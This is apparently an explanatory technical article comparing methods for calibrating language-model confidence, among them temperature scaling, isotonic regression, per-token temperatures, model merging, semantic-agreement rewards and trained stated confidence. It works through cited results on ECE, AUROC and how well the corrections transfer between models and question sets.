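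### How temperature scaling works

To fit the temperature, a developer collects questions with known answers, records the model's logits, and chooses the temperature that minimises the average of −ln(probability of the correct answer). Pretraining uses the same penalty, but fitting the temperature adjusts one number instead of billions of parameters.

With two options, a temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T. A probability of 0.97 means odds of 32.3 to 1. At a temperature of 2.5, these become 32.3^0.4, or about 4.02 to 1, which is a probability of 0.80. At the same temperature, a probability of 0.60 falls to 0.54, as its odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.18 to 1.

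Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions, each with a confidence of 0.97, and gets 80 right. The average log loss is 0.726 at a confidence of 0.97 and reaches its minimum of 0.500 at 0.80. The fitted temperature would therefore be about 2.5, which would lower each confidence to 0.80 and reduce the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.17 to 0.

Temperature scaling never changes the top token, so greedy decoding gives the same answers with the same accuracy. With two options, it also keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so AUROC stays the same.

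With more options, the order can shift. The table shows two four-option questions before and after scaling at 2.5.

| Question | Probabilities before | Top probability after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60, 0.133, 0.133, 0.133 | 0.38 |
| Second | 0.55, 0.43, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.43 |

A high temperature raises small probabilities proportionally more than large ones, so a top answer with three moderate rivals loses more confidence than one with a single strong rival. The first can therefore start with higher confidence than the second and end with lower. This reordering can raise or lower AUROC a little, but the fitting procedure does not optimise AUROC.

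### Why one temperature can be enough

Kadavath and colleagues used the same temperature, 2.5, for every evaluation of their post-trained model. The earlier example of a reward for correct answers suggests why a single temperature can work. There, training raised the model's confidence from a calibrated 0.70 to 0.84 on one group of questions and from 0.95 to 0.99 on another. A temperature of 1.75 would bring these back to 0.72 and 0.94, close to the calibrated values. But Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that a temperature can't fix.

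When one temperature isn't enough, isotonic regression is a more flexible alternative. It learns a curve that maps old confidence to new confidence and can take any shape that never goes down. Ma and colleagues compared it with temperature scaling on math word problems. On GSMHard, the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B's answer tokens fell from 0.622 to 0.091 with temperature scaling and to 0.064 with isotonic regression.

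### Two answers with the same score

Any correction that uses only the confidence score must give the same new value to every answer with the same score. In the example of 100 answers at 0.97, the 80 right and 20 wrong answers all move to 0.80. The new number is accurate as an average, and a user can decide whether a one-in-five chance of error is acceptable, but it doesn't help the user find the 20 errors. The near-certain mistakes that Simhi and colleagues collected would still be mixed in with right answers after scaling.

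Ma and colleagues' results for Qwen3 8B are a real example of this. On GSMHard, isotonic regression reduced the ECE of the model's answer tokens from 0.190 to 0.034. Nearly all the uncorrected scores were close to 1, and the model was right 81 per cent of the time, so a constant confidence of 0.81 would also have been almost perfectly calibrated. The drop in ECE is therefore not evidence that the corrected scores can be used to find errors.

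### A temperature for each token

A method needs information beyond the score to separate two answers that both score 0.97. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds one layer that computes a temperature for the next token from the model's last hidden state. The temperature applies to every logit at that position, so the top token stays the same, but two answers with the same probability can get different temperatures.

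Xie and colleagues trained the layer on a general set of instructions with responses written by GPT-4. When the model's top token matched the next token of the response, training encouraged high confidence in it. When it didn't match, training pushed the distribution towards equal probabilities for all tokens. Without this second rule, training with the ordinary penalty alone gave Llama 2 7B an ECE of 0.226 on MMLU, compared with 0.125 for the full method.

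| Model | Questions | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, one temperature | ECE, temperature per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama 2 13B | MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| Qwen 7B | MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| Llama 2 7B | TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Llama 2 13B | TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| Qwen 7B | TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |

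The MMLU rows are the closest to early-token confidence, because their score is the probability of the answer letter, while the TriviaQA score is an average over every token in the response. The models tested are early chat models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single temperature, because Xie and colleagues fitted it on the general instruction data too. Most tokens in ordinary responses aren't answers, so a temperature that suits them may be wrong for answer letters. A single temperature fitted on labelled MMLU answers would probably have done better.

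Accuracy didn't change, but the effect on discrimination is less clear because Xie and colleagues reported ECE and the Brier score, not AUROC. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so it gives some indirect evidence. For Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA, the single temperature and the temperature per token had almost the same ECE, but the single temperature had the better Brier score (0.185 against 0.200), so the temperature per token may have made the ranking worse. For Qwen on MMLU, the temperature per token improved the Brier score from 0.215 to 0.190, which may partly reflect better ranking.

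On TruthfulQA, the method cut ECE by more than half in all three models. Yet giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's average accuracy would have produced a better Brier score for each. For Llama 2 7B, this constant would have scored 0.218, compared with 0.264 for the per-token temperature.

### Mixing the base model back in

Base models are often well calibrated, so another approach is to move a post-trained model part of the way back to its base version. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, did this by taking a weighted average of the two models' parameters, where a weight λ of 0 gives the base model and 1 gives the instruction-tuned model. Jang and colleagues had used almost the same interpolation in their coin-flip experiments. Merging needs no further training, and it changes the answers as well as the confidence.

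The table shows results for Gemma 3 12B. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and ToxiGen tests whether it avoids toxic content. Higher ToxiGen scores mean safer output.

| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | Hard mathematics | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 16.3% | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.219 | 40.7% | 38.8% | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.352 | 55.5% | 48.5% | 54.6 |
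| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 55.1% | 58.2 |
| 1 | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 55.8% | 86.4 |

On MMLU-Pro, the merged model at a weight of 0.4 is more accurate than either parent and has less than half the ECE of the instruction-tuned one. Hu and colleagues found similar results for other models and benchmarks. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a merged Llama 3.1 8B reached 33.0 per cent accuracy with an ECE of 0.065, compared with 29.1 per cent and 0.320 for the instruction-tuned version.

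At a merging weight of 0.4, however, Gemma follows instructions only about half as often as the instruction-tuned model, and its accuracy on hard mathematics falls by 17 percentage points. A weight of 0.9 preserves both abilities but loses about two thirds of the safety gain on ToxiGen, and the ECE is still 0.430. Hu and colleagues point out that no merged model was less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download. That matters for public release, but a company that replaced a safer assistant with a merged model would still be making its product less safe.

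Hu and colleagues are right that temperature scaling can't improve accuracy or the variety of a model's writing, and that it needs labelled answers for each task. But someone who only wants accurate probabilities can get them from temperature scaling without weakening the model's other abilities. Hu and colleagues assess merging by accuracy and ECE, so it remains unclear whether merging improves discrimination.

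A possible compromise is to answer with the instruction-tuned model and use the base model only to correct the instruction-tuned model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Luo and colleagues that does this without labelled answers.

### Rewarding agreement only when it is right

An ordinary reward for correct answers doesn't discourage confident errors, so Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, added a second reward that does. During GRPO training, the model writes eight responses to each question, and another model judges which of them mean the same thing. If a response agrees with a share a of the other seven, the extra reward is

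a if the response is right, and 1 − a if it is wrong.

Suppose five responses are right and the other three all give the same wrong answer. Each right response agrees with four of the other seven and earns 4/7, or 0.57. Each wrong response differs from five of the other seven and earns 5/7, or 0.71. If the three wrong answers had all been different, each would have earned 1. Training therefore discourages the model from settling on one wrong answer.

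The example also shows that this reward can't work alone, because it scores the wrong responses higher than the right ones. Adding the ordinary reward of 1 for correctness at equal weight gives a right response 1.57 and a wrong one at most 1. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B without the correctness reward, its accuracy fell to about 3 per cent after 2,000 questions.

They trained three models on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, which often require combining several facts, and tested them on HotpotQA and three other sets of questions. The confidence score came from 16 sampled responses, which another model grouped by meaning. It is 1 if all the responses agree and 0.5 if they split evenly between two answers. The table gives averages over the four sets.

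| Model | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 41.6% | 0.173 | 0.747 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Correctness only | 44.9% | 0.186 | 0.767 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both rewards | 43.0% | 0.108 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None added | 33.2% | 0.259 | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Correctness only | 33.8% | 0.258 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Both rewards | 32.9% | 0.111 | 0.868 |
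| Mistral 7B | None added | 42.9% | 0.201 | 0.743 |
| Mistral 7B | Correctness only | 44.3% | 0.206 | 0.748 |
| Mistral 7B | Both rewards | 44.3% | 0.130 | 0.805 |

Both calibration and discrimination improved in all three models. The combined reward lowered accuracy by at most 1.8 percentage points compared with training on correctness alone. The gains also held on questions unlike those in the training set. On TriviaQA, a cut-off that accepted 10 per cent of Qwen's wrong answers accepted about 70 per cent of its right ones with this training, but less than 40 per cent without it.

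The AUROC figures may be somewhat too high. Yu and colleagues counted a question as right if at least half of its 16 responses were right. Right responses agree with one another, so a question can't count as right if its responses are scattered over many answers. This scoring rule probably raises the AUROC for the untrained models too, so it doesn't explain the improvement.

They also did not measure first-token confidence. If each possible answer starts with a different token, a model that spreads its wrong answers more widely should also spread its first-token probability more widely when it is wrong. The training might therefore also improve first-token confidence, which takes less compute to measure, but someone would need to test this.

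Rewarding a model for calibration doesn't always improve discrimination. Yu and colleagues also tested RLCR, an earlier method that rewards a model both for being right and for stating an accurate confidence. In all three cases, the RLCR models' stated confidence had a lower average ECE than the untrained models' sampled confidence, but its AUROC was also lower, by 0.045 to 0.085. Part of the AUROC gap may come from comparing stated confidence with sampled confidence.

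### Training a model to state its confidence

Another approach trains the number that a model writes when asked how sure it is. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, had models answer a question and then write a confidence from 0 to 100 per cent. At the position of that number, the model gives a probability qᵢ to each possible value i. The training penalty is

Σ qᵢ × (y − i/100)²,

where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If answers of a certain kind are right 70 per cent of the time, always stating 100 costs 0.30 on average and always stating 70 costs 0.21, the lowest possible figure.

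The penalty is lowest when the model gives a single number all the probability. A perfectly trained model would write "70" with complete certainty, so the useful information in this token is the number itself rather than the probability the model assigns to it.

Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which took about four minutes on four GPUs. They then tested the models on HotpotQA and four other datasets. These are the averages over all five datasets.

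| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.8% | 57.5% | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.7% | 56.1% | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 53.9% | 53.3% | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

The method improved both measures and lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points. But the models' stated confidence was poor at the start, and after training, it still doesn't clearly beat an untrained first-token score. On TriviaQA, the trained confidence had an AUROC of 0.682 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.766 for Qwen2.5 7B. Gabriel and Wang's first-token score had AUROCs of 0.794 and 0.772 for the same models, though with different prompts and a different sample of questions.

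The trained Llama model's confidence partly predicted whether its answer would be correct, even before it wrote the answer. When Li and colleagues asked for the confidence first, the average AUROC was 0.643, compared with 0.674 when the model answered first.

### Reading the hidden state or asking again

A probe can use information in the hidden state without changing the model or reducing its accuracy. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on Llama's last hidden state at the end of the response. Its average AUROC was 0.656 and its ECE was 0.131, compared with 0.674 and 0.108 for full training. The probe achieved more than three quarters of full training's improvement in AUROC. It did worse when it started from random values (AUROC 0.634, ECE 0.200), so the way a probe is trained also matters.

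How much a probe helps depends on the questions. Orgad and colleagues' probes did better than token probabilities on TriviaQA, but Kumaran and colleagues' probe of Gemma did no better than the output probability on SimpleQA. A probe can detect an error only if the model's hidden state differs between right and wrong answers.

Combining scores can also add information, although Gabriel and Wang raised AUROC by only 0.021 by combining first-token confidence with semantic agreement. Combining three scores of the same kind may add even less. Li and colleagues tested a method that asks a model three times for several candidate answers and averages the stated confidences. The average AUROC hardly changed for Llama or Qwen but rose from 0.522 to 0.595 for Ministral. Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86.8 to 37.2 per cent, perhaps because the prompt asked for several answers at once.

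Asking a model to check its own answer requires no training. Ma and colleagues asked models whether their answers were correct and used the probability of "True" as the confidence score. On GSMHard, this lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.622 for the answer tokens to 0.333 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.298 to 0.285 for Qwen3 4B. Adding this question to the end of the original response worked about as well as starting a new prompt and cut the extra tokens to process by 88 per cent.

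Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the answer as the user's when asking for this kind of judgement, because models were less confident in answers that appeared to come from the user. In GPT-5.2, this lowered ECE by 0.077 to 0.113. It probably improves discrimination less, since their plots generally showed no clear separation between confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong ones.

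### Corrections that don't carry over

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression need fewer labelled answers than the training methods. Ma and colleagues found that 50 were enough for substantial improvements. Harder questions needed fewer, because a model's overconfidence can't be detected until it gets some answers wrong. Qwen3 8B was wrong on only about 4 per cent of GSM8K problems, so 50 random answers would include about two errors. Ma and colleagues suggest collecting extra wrong answers, but the fitting would then have to adjust for the excess, or the corrected confidence would be too low.

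The larger problem is that a correction fitted to one model or set of questions may not suit another. Ma and colleagues fitted corrections for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B on one dataset, then applied them unchanged elsewhere. Positive numbers in the table mean the correction made calibration worse.

| Fitted on | Applied to | Change in ECE, isotonic | Change in ECE, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | −0.209 | −0.083 |
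| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | +0.189 | +0.213 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | −0.034 | −0.054 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | +0.242 | −0.011 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | +0.458 | +0.658 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | −0.527 | −0.318 |

Llama answered about 82 per cent of GSM8K problems correctly but only 35 per cent of those in the harder GSMHard. A confidence correction fitted on GSM8K still helped on GSMHard, though it was too weak. Fitting the correction on GSMHard instead made Llama far too unsure on GSM8K.

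Applying Qwen's temperature to Llama on GSM8K gave the worst result. Llama's ECE rose from about 0.17 to about 0.82, which equals its accuracy and is the highest ECE an underconfident model can have. Its adjusted confidence must therefore have been close to zero on nearly every answer. The same mismatch may appear to help on GSMHard only because most answers there are wrong, so low confidence is closer to the truth.

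The size of the vocabulary probably explains how confidence could fall so far. Qwen's fitted temperature on GSM8K was 3.90, while Llama's own was 1.82. With two options, a temperature of 3.90 lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.76. But if the remaining 0.01 is spread evenly over 100,000 other tokens, the same temperature lowers the top token's probability to less than 0.001, because each of the other tokens becomes much more likely relative to it. Real distributions aren't this even, but the example shows why, for multiple-choice questions, it is safer to rescale the probabilities of the permitted options to sum to 1 before applying a temperature.

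Trained methods can have the same problem. When Li and colleagues trained Llama's stated confidence on school mathematics instead of HotpotQA, its ECE on mathematics fell from 0.128 to 0.075. But its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.041 to 0.231, and its AUROC on TriviaQA fell from 0.682 to 0.598.

A fixed cut-off can fail even when a score ranks answers equally well everywhere. Suppose 60 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones score above a cut-off of 0.9. In a subject where the model is right 80 per cent of the time, 96 per cent of the answers above the cut-off are right. In a subject where it is right 30 per cent of the time, the figure falls to 72 per cent. A new prompt can cause the same problem by changing the model's accuracy.

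### Access to the probabilities

Temperature scaling requires token probabilities, while merging, probes and per-token temperatures require access to the model itself. Li and colleagues say that logits are often unavailable to users. Some proprietary models have provided token probabilities, which Plaut and colleagues used from GPT-4 Turbo and Kumaran and colleagues used from GPT-4o. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reported the probability of "true" for GPT-5.2, so they presumably had some access too. The same services may no longer return probabilities, or may not return them for other models, so users need to check the current documentation for the exact model.

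Partial access to token probabilities may not be enough. A service that returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens provides the top probability, but not the hundred probabilities that Gabriel and Wang's entropy score uses. The documentation should also state whether the probabilities are calculated before or after the sampling temperature is applied, because a correction fitted on one kind would be wrong for the other.

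A user who can't see token probabilities can still ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answer starts the same way, but the repeated runs use up most of the computation that reading early-token confidence would save.

A second model can also estimate confidence in a model's answers. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to judge GPT-4o's answers, and its estimates had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. AUROC rose only from 0.595 to 0.628, so the second model was much better at estimating how often GPT-4o was right than at identifying which answers were wrong.
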